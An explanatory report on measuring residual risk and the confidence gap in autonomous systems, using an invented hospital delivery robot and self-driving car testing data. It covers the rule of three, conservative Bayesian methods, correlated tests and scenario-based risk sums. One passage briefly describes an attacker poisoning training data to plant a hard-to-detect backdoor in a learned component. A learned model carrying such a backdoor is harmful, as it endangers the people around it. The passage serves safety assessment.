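# Quantifying the Risk That Remains in Autonomous Systems After Safety and Cybersecurity Measures

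## What residual risk and confidence deficit mean

Robots and self-driving vehicles share corridors, factory floors and roads with people, and they can injure someone when they misread what is around them. Developers reduce that danger by changing the design, fitting brakes and emergency stops, testing the machine in simulation and on real routes, and defending its software and radio links against attack. Some danger always remains, which safety engineers call residual risk. Whoever decides whether the machine may go into service needs to know how large that risk is and how much to trust the estimate.

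The size of the residual risk and the strength of the evidence for that estimate are separate questions. A developer can base an estimate of one serious injury in ten million hours on years of operating records or on a guess, and the figure looks the same either way. A confidence deficit is the amount by which the evidence for an estimate falls short of what the decision needs.

A hypothetical hospital robot illustrates these terms. The small robot carries medicines, meals and linen between wards. Its operational design domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which its makers designed it and the hospital approved it, covers the corridors and lifts of the main building. A perception network uses camera images to detect people and obstacles. This network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit rules. The robot receives orders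 and software updates over the hospital's wireless network.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic terms come from general product safety. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, define them in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the robot's moving weight. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place.

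The probability of harm depends on how likely it is that someone comes within reach of the hazard, that something goes wrong, and that the person can't get out of the way. A patient walking down the corridor with a drip stand is within reach of the robot. If the robot then fails to brake, that is a hazardous event in the guide's terms, and whether harm follows depends partly on whether the patient can step aside. The hospital can lower these likelihoods by sending the robot out at night when the corridors are empty, improving the braking, or making the robot loud enough to hear. A lower top speed also reduces the severity of any harm.

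Every product includes hazards and so carries some residual risk. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level a society accepts in a given context. People often take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which the guide treats as a misunderstanding. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" so that nobody reads the name as a guarantee. An acceptance criterion turns tolerable risk into a condition, fixed in advance, that the remaining risk must meet before the system may be used.

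Some residual risk comes from the measures themselves. ISO/IEC puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second and information for users last, because guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. A measure can also create a new hazard. For example, an emergency stop that protects a patient in front of the robot might throw a tray of hot food at a patient beside it. The guide's examples of risk reduction include training, supervision and protective equipment but no defences against attackers. Its definition is still broad enough to include such defences, as it must be for a networked robot. Residual risk here means the probability and severity of harm that remain after all chosen safety and security measures are in place.

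The number of people a system injures depends on how much it is used as well as on its rate of harm. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, separates the risk of a system from exposure to that risk, which grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in use. If the delivery robot caused one harmful collision per 100,000 trips and made 20 trips a day (both figures are invented), a single robot would average almost 14 years between such collisions. A fleet of 500 would have about 36 a year.

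### A failure rate and a confidence in it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. It notes that if the severity of the harm stays fixed, limiting the risk means limiting how often the failure happens. The hospital holds severity fixed by counting only harmful collisions, those in which the robot injures a person. In this invented example, its target is at most 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions, claimed with 95% confidence, and its evidence is 60,000 real missions on the final software without one.

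The target combines a failure rate, which describes the robot at work in its hospital, with a confidence level, which describes the strength of the evidence about the robot. Together they form a confidence bound, a limit that the true failure rate is claimed, with the stated confidence, not to exceed. Better brakes would change the true rate, while another year of observing the same robot would change only what the hospital may claim about that rate.

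The failure probability an assessor should expect depends on the assessor's confidence as well as on the value the assessor thinks most likely. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives the example of an assessor who thinks a safety function's most likely probability of failure, each time the system calls on it, is 0.003. If the assessor has little doubt, the average over all the values the assessor considers possible is 0.004. If the assessor has a lot of doubt, the average rises to 0.01, although the most likely value is still 0.003. More doubt raises the average because the true probability could be far above 0.003 but can be no lower than zero. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system should therefore expect more failures in the doubtful case.

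Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed no more than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure rate implied by their beliefs was 0.01, right at that limit. One case study with 12 people proves little about experts in general, and the researchers used the result only to argue that their lopsided curve was plausible.

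Safety practice has not consistently required a stated level of confidence. In 2007, IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of computer-based systems, required at least 70% confidence in some hardware data, but its part on software did not mention confidence. British regulators already expected risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study of computers in the nuclear industry, in which two of the 2007 paper's three authors took part, had proposed that confidence in the truth of the claim should also be as high as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted this rule by 2007. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, revived the idea for systems with learned components.

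### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about the robot comes in two kinds, and evidence affects them differently. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation in the robot's surroundings. For example, nobody can predict how many visitors will step out of a doorway into its path next Tuesday. Even if the hospital knew the true collision rate exactly, the number of collisions in the next 100,000 missions would still vary. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on automated driving, attributes it to the inadequacy of the models that people or machines use to interpret the world. For example, the hospital may not know whether the perception network recognises a patient lying under a blanket on a trolley. The software already determines the answer, and a test could reveal it.

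This distinction took some time to settle for software. Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some experts in the 1970s thought reliability was meaningless for programs, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. It is now widely accepted that reliability does apply to programs, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will cause a failure or when they will occur. The failure rate of the robot's software therefore depends partly on the hospital, and it may change if the robot moves to a children's ward, even if the code stays the same.

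The record of 60,000 hypothetical missions involves both kinds of doubt. The absence of harmful collisions might mean that the true rate is very low, or it might be luck. A statistical bound accounts for luck, but not for the possibility that staff failed to report a bruised shin or that most of the missions took place at night. Bloomfield and colleagues call this second kind of doubt uncertainty in the assessment, as opposed to uncertainty in the world, and thought their field had neglected it.

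### Two meanings of "95% confidence"

Statisticians use the word confidence in two senses, and a safety claim can mean either.

In the classical sense, confidence is a method's success rate over many uses. Many hospitals might each run their own robot for a while, record its collisions and use the same method to compute an upper limit on its collision rate. If the method has 95% confidence, at least 95% of those limits will be at or above the true rate for the robot concerned. Any single limit is either right or wrong, and the 95% is not the probability that a particular robot meets its target.

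The Bayesian sense of confidence supplies that probability. The assessor starts with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible rates before seeing the missions, and updates it on the evidence. Confidence of 95% then means that, after the update, the assessor assigns a 95% probability to the rate being within the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues use confidence in this sense because it lets them handle test data and expert judgement in one framework. However, the result depends on the prior, so two assessors with the same 60,000 invented missions can reach different confidence levels because one trusted the design more to begin with.

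The classical method's main attraction is that it needs no prior. It still needs assumptions about how the missions arose, usually that they were alike and independent, and it has no natural way to include what an engineer knows about the brakes. Neither the classical nor the Bayesian sense of confidence is correct for all purposes. A developer who writes "95% confidence" should say which sense is meant and, if it is Bayesian, state the prior, so that readers can check the claim.

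### Confidence deficit and assurance deficit

"Confidence deficit" appears to have no standard definition in safety engineering. This report uses it to mean the gap between the confidence a decision requires in a safety claim and the confidence the evidence supports. In the delivery robot example, the decision requires 95% confidence (an invented figure) in a stated collision rate. The deficit is the amount by which the evidence falls short of 95%. If the evidence meets that requirement, there is no deficit, even if the hospital still has much uncertainty about the robot.

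How much confidence to require is a subjective judgement, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the University of York. Standards help in some fields, and elsewhere people have to decide case by case. The page's "practical guidance" section contains only "To be determined". Dstl ties the requirement to the stakes, so a fleet of thousands in service for years needs more assurance than a handful of machines on a short trial.

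"Assurance deficit" is an established term with a narrower meaning than "confidence deficit". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses it for any gap in knowledge that rules out total confidence in a safety argument. For example, testers may have run the wrong version of the software or skipped a step, or the results may have been corrupted between collection and analysis. An assurance deficit is therefore a specific gap that someone can record and assign to a colleague. A confidence deficit is the overall shortfall, to which many such gaps may contribute, and it need not exist even though some assurance deficits always will.

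Hawkins and colleagues list four responses to an assurance deficit: change the design, restrict the operation, add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more support for the evidence already in it. The hospital might fit a simple contact bumper that works regardless of what the perception network detects, or keep the robot away from the emergency department. The University of York's guidance on *Managing assurance deficits* adds a fifth response, accepting the risk, and suggests that operators could lift restrictions as they learn more from use.

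Closing a gap in the evidence does not always raise confidence. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the missing evidence may count against the claim. If the hospital finally tests the robot with patients on crutches and the robot fails to detect some of them, the assurance deficit is closed but the safety claim is weaker than before. The number of open assurance deficits is therefore a poor measure of confidence.

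The definition of confidence deficit looks like a subtraction, and it can be calculated as one when the evidence is purely statistical, because both quantities can then be numbers. For any other evidence, Hawkins and colleagues argue that people first have to reason in words about where the uncertainty lies, and they leave quantification to those who expect it to be more useful. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure, usually mixes both kinds of evidence. The size of the deficit is then a matter of judgement, and a percentage attached to it can easily look more reliable than it is.

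### Why robots leave so much doubt

Burton and McDermid trace much of the doubt about automated vehicles to complexity. They call a system complex when it behaves in ways that nobody would predict from knowing its parts and how they interact. They sort the resulting uncertainty by where it arises. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be in every situation the system may meet. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the argument and evidence that the system is safe, and the other two contribute to it. This classification organises the problem without measuring it, and it helps to explain why an open environment, a learned component and an attacker call for different evidence.

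The environment mostly makes the system hard to specify fully. A hospital corridor is open because nobody can list everything that will happen in it. Designers may specify that a robot should "give way to people" without covering a nurse who crouches behind a linen cart, or a confused patient who grabs the robot and won't let go. Burton and McDermid use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they managed to specify. Designers can describe some of the missing situations but can't assign them a probability. Others never occurred to anyone, and nothing in the robot or its test plan shows that they are missing. Burton and McDermid call this second condition ontological uncertainty, and resolving it takes information from outside the system.

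For the learned component, the doubt concerns the machine itself. Engineers justify very low failure rates in conventional systems partly by understanding how the system works, since testing alone cannot support such claims. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this understanding is not available for machine learning, because developers produce the behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples and cannot inspect the inner workings in enough detail. Rueß and Burton list several possible problems: the training data may not represent the real setting, the training procedure may leave errors even on examples the network has already seen, and small changes in an input may change the output. The robot might recognise a wheelchair in a thousand test images but miss one under a flickering light, and no one could have predicted that failure by inspecting the network.

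Burton and McDermid also place security vulnerabilities under technical uncertainty, which accounts for the flaw in the software but not the person who exploits it. Unlike a hazard such as a wet floor, an attacker looks for the robot's weak spot and may wait months before using it. Dstl gives the example of an adversary who alters a small amount of training data to create a backdoor. The network then misbehaves only in very specific circumstances, so the change is hard to spot in testing. Some people conclude that probabilities cannot be applied to security at all, because attacks are intentional. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that view and compare it to the old reluctance to speak of software reliability. Either way, the hospital's 60,000 invented missions provide very little evidence about attackers unless someone was trying to attack the robot during them.

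## What failure-free testing and operation can prove

Leaving attackers aside, the hospital's 60,000 invented missions without a harmful collision are strong evidence against high injury rates but weak evidence against low ones. A robot that injured someone once in every 1,000 missions on average would almost certainly have done so by now, but one that did so once in every 100,000, the most the hospital will accept, could easily have completed 60,000 without injuring anyone.

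### The rule of three

Suppose that every mission has the same probability p of a harmful collision and that no mission affects another. The probability of one mission without a collision is then 1 − p, and the probability of n such missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to exp(−pn), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −pn.

If the true rate were 5 per 100,000, the robot would have had a probability of exp(−3), or 5%, of completing 60,000 missions without a harmful collision. At any higher rate the probability would have been smaller still. A hospital that clears robots on such a record will therefore clear a robot with a rate above 5 per 100,000 at most 5% of the time, and this is the classical sense of 95% confidence. In general, after n missions without a failure:

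confidence that the rate is at most p = 1 − exp(−pn)

Confidence reaches 95% when pn is about 3, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the robot, 3/60,000 is 5 per 100,000, five times the invented target of 1 per 100,000. The hospital can also calculate its confidence that the robot meets the target, which is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%, against the required 95%. Both results describe the same confidence deficit. To eliminate it, the hospital needs a total of about 300,000 missions without a harmful collision, 240,000 more than it has. At an invented 20 missions a day per robot, the additional missions would take one robot almost 33 years and a fleet of 50 about eight months.

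The robot may injure people far less often than the bound of 5 per 100,000 missions, but 60,000 missions are too few to show it.

### After a failure

A harmful collision during the test raises the bound but doesn't make the record useless. The confidence is now the probability that a robot with rate p would have had more collisions than the hospital saw. With k collisions in n missions:

confidence = 1 − exp(−pn) × (1 + pn + (pn)²/2! + … + (pn)ᵏ/k!)

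Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If k is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

| Harmful collisions (invented) | 95% bound after 60,000 missions | Missions needed to support 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 per 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 per 100,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 10.5 per 100,000 | 630,000 |
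| 3 | 12.9 per 100,000 | 775,000 |

The hospital has to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of collisions beforehand. Suppose it plans for 300,000 missions, sees one collision, and then extends the test to 474,000 because a test that long permits one collision. A robot exactly at the target rate would pass at one stage or the other about 8% of the time, so the hospital could no longer claim 95% confidence.

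### Rates too low to test

The hospital's target is modest compared with some in aviation and rail. Aviation authorities have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and one safety-critical processor for urban trains had to fail less than once per trillion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether anyone could show that a complex computer system met such a requirement. They did not think the requirements absurd, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

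They imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under a Bayesian model of that ignorance, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run for another t₀ without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. If the hospital knew nothing about its robot except that it had completed 60,000 missions without a harmful collision, it should put the chance of completing another 300,000 without one at one in six.

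Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as the test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves reliability only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

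Other kinds of evidence did not make up for the limits of testing. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on, but in experiments the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer can be very confident in a system after a feasible amount of testing only if they held very strong beliefs about it beforehand, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis.

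### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars, with miles in place of missions. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

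A fleet that drives this far will probably have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure its death rate, and how many to show that the rate was lower than human drivers' rate.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
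| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer over the 11 billion miles, and a 50% chance over 5 billion. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles, which the hundred cars would take nearly 10,000 years to drive. The required distance therefore grows as the fleet's rate approaches the human one.

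These figures are optimistic in treating the human rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release cannot by itself show that a self-driving car is safe enough, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. That conclusion depends on how rare deaths are and how far a fleet can drive. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 20 million by 2020, and commercial robotaxis have added to the total since.

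### Adding what people knew before the test

Bayesian methods can include what the hospital knew before the first mission, but they usually need a prior that covers every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. Engineers are commonly advised to pick a convenient mathematical curve. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini objects that this makes them pretend to know more than they do. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of the curve can determine the result.

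Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the target that is compatible with that statement. Researchers developed it for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to vehicles, which, unlike reactor protection systems, can be expected to fail occasionally.

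The assessor begins with the rate ε (epsilon) that the developers aimed for, which is lower than the target p, and a confidence θ (theta) that they achieved it. In the hospital example, which uses invented figures, ε is 1 harmful collision per million missions and θ is 90%. The assessor doesn't specify how the 90% is spread over rates below ε, or where the other 10% lies above it.

Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. This prior puts all of the 90% at ε, the highest rate allowed for it, because a clean record is stronger evidence for lower rates. It puts the other 10% just above p, where a robot misses the target by so little that a clean record is hardly surprising. A clean record would soon rule out much higher rates.

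Bayes' rule then weights each belief by how probable it makes the record. The 90% at ε gets a weight of θ × exp(−εn), and the 10% just above p gets (1 − θ) × exp(−pn). The confidence in the target is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by exp(−εn) gives:

confidence = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−(p − ε)n))

This is Zhao and colleagues' theorem for the case without failures, except that the formula here uses a close approximation of their (1 − p)ⁿ.

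For the robot, (p − ε)n is 0.54 and exp(−0.54) is 0.583, so the confidence is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.0583), or 93.9%. It would reach 95% after about 83,000 missions without a harmful collision. That is 23,000 more than the hospital has run, whereas the classical method required 240,000 more. However, the hospital was 90% confident before the 60,000 missions that the robot met a much stricter goal, and those missions added less than four percentage points.

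### When the conservative method needs more evidence

Prior confidence can lower or raise the mileage required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compared their method with the RAND study, using the human death rate as the target and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula above reproduces both figures. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely requires almost exactly the RAND mileage.

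The same thing happens with the invented robot, for which the classical method needs 300,000 missions.

| Prior confidence in 1 per million | Confidence in the target after 60,000 missions | Failure-free missions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | none |
| 90% | 93.9% | 83,000 |
| 80% | 87.3% | 173,000 |
| 50% | 63.2% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 16.0% | 571,000 |

If the hospital's prior confidence is below about 56%, the conservative method needs more missions than the classical one. It also needs more when the goal is close to the target, because a robot that meets the goal and one that just misses the target are then almost equally likely to produce a clean record. With 90% prior confidence, the two methods need the same number of missions when the goal is about three quarters of the target rate. If the goal is no stricter than the target, no number of clean missions is enough, because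 the assessor has given no reason to expect a failure rate below the goal.

Even one failure can greatly reduce the confidence that testing supports. When failures occur, the assessor also states the lowest failure rate physically possible, since tyres and motors sometimes break however good the software is. The least favourable prior may then move the trusted belief from ε down to this floor, where a failure is so unlikely that a single one counts heavily against the belief. Suppose the robot's floor is 1 harmful collision per billion missions (an invented figure) and one collision occurs in the 60,000 missions. The confidence the hospital can guarantee drops from 93.9% to well under 1%, and it would need about a million missions in total to reach 95%. With one collision, the classical method needs 474,000.

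That result is the lowest confidence compatible with a very sparse statement of belief, and should not be read as the hospital's real opinion of the robot. An assessor who could say more about where the 90% lies would get a higher figure. The method is similarly conservative in the vehicle example. To support a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles, while the Bayesian who treated all rates as equally likely needs 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues also compare their figure with a RAND result of 5 billion miles, but the comparison is loose because RAND's figure supports an easier claim, that a fleet with a true rate of 0.872 is better than human drivers at 1.09.

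A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a target differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of collisions. A hospital that reused the first prior to forecast injuries for its insurer could underestimate them, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The 90% removes the need for more than 200,000 missions, so the hospital has to justify that number. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks in the past, and finding what fraction of them turned out, after long use, to be free of dangerous faults. The assessor then lowers the figure to allow for doubts about the data, and may raise it after simulated operation without failures, to the extent that the simulation can be trusted.

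Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that a short record of success is weak evidence that a development method will succeed again. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a probability of 90% with this formula, the hospital would need eight earlier robots from the same developer, all of which met the goal of 1 per million. Using the rule of three to show that they did would take about 3 million missions per robot. The earlier robots would also have to resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

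A simple protective device, such as a contact bumper that bypasses the perception network, offers a better foundation. Engineers can analyse it by conventional methods, and Zhao and colleagues base their example of 90% confidence on safety channels of this kind. However, the argument applies only to the bumper and the collisions it can make harmless. It does not cover a robot that spills hot soup on a patient without touching anyone. Strigini adds that the benefit of any monitor depends on which dangerous situations the main control system gets into, and that a monitor is less likely to be flawless as the environment becomes more complex.

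An assessor who has already seen the clean record of the 60,000 missions risks counting it twice, once in choosing 90% and again in the formula. The easiest protection is to write down θ before the test starts.

### Missions that are not typical or not independent

Both the classical and the conservative calculations assume that the missions are a fair sample of the robot's future work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 48,000 of the 60,000 took place at night and the hospital now wants to run the robot by day. Only the other 12,000 missions are direct evidence about daytime use, and the rule of three gives a bound of 25 per 100,000, which is 25 times the target. A further problem arises when the conditions themselves change, especially for a learned component.

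The calculations also assume that missions are independent, but failures often come in clusters. A strip of sunlight on a polished floor may confuse the robot on every trip for an hour. If the sun never reached that floor during the test, thousands of missions there may provide little more evidence than a single mission would.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how much such a doubt matters by adding a second unknown to the conservative method, the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. This probability equals the ordinary failure rate if tests are independent and is higher if failures cluster. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method again finds the least favourable prior.

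Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In one example, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% upper bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 tests if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that outcomes cluster, the bound rises to one failure in ten tests. In the worst case, each success guarantees the next, so a long run of successes is no more informative than the first one.

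For the robot, this becomes a problem only after several hundred thousand clean missions. If the hospital allows a 1% chance (an invented figure) that collisions cluster, its confidence after 60,000 clean missions falls only from 93.9% to 93.5%, and it reaches 95% after about 101,000 missions instead of 83,000. Confidence peaks at 98% after roughly 450,000 clean missions, then declines to below 40% after 5 million. A robot that just met the goal of 1 harmful collision per million missions should have had about five by then, so a clean record is too good to be explained by that rate. The hospital should suspect that the missions were unusually easy or that nobody was recording the collisions.

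The decline doesn't occur if the assessor can give some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, since a faultless system would explain any number of successes. Salako and Zhao consider this reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for the software of a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. They also found that a few isolated failures can eventually help, because they rule out a system in which each success guarantees the next. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, although this takes many more tests. For the hospital, this means checking the records and the mix of missions before collecting another hundred thousand.

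### Carrying evidence over from an earlier version

All 60,000 missions used the final software, but software usually changes again later. A developer who finds a fault will correct it, and the correction may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be highly confident in a corrected program except to run it for a long time and see no failure from the change. IEC 61508 similarly requires "proven in use" evidence to come from an identical system in identical conditions, so a single update resets the robot's count of failure-free missions to zero.

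Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, think this too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, and the old record is still relevant. They propose that the assessor state a confidence φ (phi) that the new version is no worse than the old one, and give reasons. One reason might be that the developers removed a known defect, in which case the doubt depends on how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. The developers may also have added an independent monitor that can only stop the robot, so the new version should fail only where the old one did. A better development process is weaker support, because a good process sometimes produces a poor system. The hospital might also have tested the robot under conditions that the engineers expected to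 be harder than those in service, but that argument fails if they were wrong.

Even a small doubt about whether an updated version is as safe as the old one can add millions of miles to the driving required. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support their 95% claim. If the assessor is certain that an updated version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, far more than the 69 million needed for a new car assessed from scratch.

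This apparent paradox arises because the assessment from scratch starts with 90% confidence that the car itself meets the strict goal, while the assessment of the updated version starts only with the belief that the new version is no worse than its predecessor. If the developer can also argue directly that the new version meets the goal, the assessor should use that argument.

If the hospital is 95% sure (an invented figure) that the robot's new software is no worse than the old, the same formula gives it 88% confidence in the target on the day of an update. It would need about 101,000 clean missions on the new version to get back to 95%. A developer who issues an update every month may never reach that number on any version. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ignoring small updates might be defensible if a simple safety device determines the overall accident rate, since changes to the learned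 component behind it may then matter little. They call this a first approximation, because a changed component can also create different dangers for the device to handle.

Strigini suggests that a developer who cannot prove a very low accident rate for the whole life of a fleet should make a claim about a shorter period. If the developer starts out 90% confident that accidents are extremely rare, a period without accidents supports a probability of roughly 94% that there will be none over a future period five times as long. One vehicle that operates for a year without an accident could justify five more vehicle-years, and if those also pass without one, the six together could justify thirty more. Tying the fleet's growth to its record limits how many people are exposed if the prior confidence was misplaced. The calculation assumes that the vehicles and their surroundings do not change.

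## Adding up risk over known situations and estimating the unknown ones

The rule of three gives a trip down an empty corridor at night the same weight as a trip past a crowded lift, so its result doesn't help the hospital identify which situations are most dangerous. Developers can instead list the situations a system encounters, estimate the risk in each one and add up the results. This uses much more of what they know, but it covers only the situations on the list, so they also need to estimate the risk from situations that aren't on it.

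### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

Carmakers have a standard for this work, ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022. It covers harm that a vehicle causes when none of its parts are faulty but its performance is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the hospital can use the same method for its robot.

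The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. For the robot, an empty corridor is known and not hazardous. A glass door that the camera tends to miss is known and hazardous. A foil balloon from the gift shop drifting in front of the camera is unknown and hazardous until someone thinks of it. The remaining scenarios are unknown and not hazardous. Developers try to reduce the risk from both hazardous areas by looking for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, then changing the design or restricting where the system may operate.

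According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The size of the known or unknown area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so discovering a hundred rare hazards may reduce risk less than fixing a common one.

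ISO 21448 leaves developers to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but sets no limits on the number or probability of the hazardous scenarios that remain.

### Adding up the known situations

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the basic calculation. Both work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. For each situation, they multiply how often the vehicle meets it (the exposure) by the probability of a crash and by the severity of the consequences, then add up the products:

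risk = sum over all situations of (exposure × probability of harm × severity)

The hospital might begin with three situations. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Encounters per 100,000 missions | Probability of injury in each | Injuries per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out of a doorway | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 |
| A bed comes round a blind corner | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
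| A patient on crutches crosses the robot's path | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

The total is half the hospital's target of 1 per 100,000, which leaves the other half for everything not in the table. Patients on crutches contribute as much to the total as beds do, although the robot meets them half as often.

This sum doesn't include severity because the hospital counts only collisions that injure someone. A developer who distinguishes between bruises and deaths can calculate a separate total for each. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a tolerable rate for each level of severity and applies that limit to each scenario separately. The limit doesn't cap the total, since twenty scenarios that each just meet it add up to twenty times the limit.

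Some known situations are so rare that a developer may accept them without countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a tree falling in front of a car on a German motorway, which is estimated to happen six times in a billion hours.

### How uncertain the total is

Every number in such a sum is an estimate. In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) worked out how far off the result might be. They used 63 hours of recordings from one car, which 20 experienced drivers drove around a fixed 50-kilometre route. They extracted three types of scenario from the recordings and simulated how a simple adaptive cruise control would respond, with no driver to intervene.

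The number of encounters varies from hour to hour, so an average over 63 hours is uncertain. The recorded encounters are also only a sample of the speeds and distances that occur in traffic, and the simulations cover only some of the possible combinations. To measure the effect of the limited recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp used bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new sets of encounters at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the crash probability for each set. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on which encounters the car happened to record.

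If E is the number of encounters per hour, p the crash probability and σ the standard deviation of each estimate, the uncertainties combine as follows:

variance of the risk = E²σₚ² + p²σ_E² + σ_E²σₚ²

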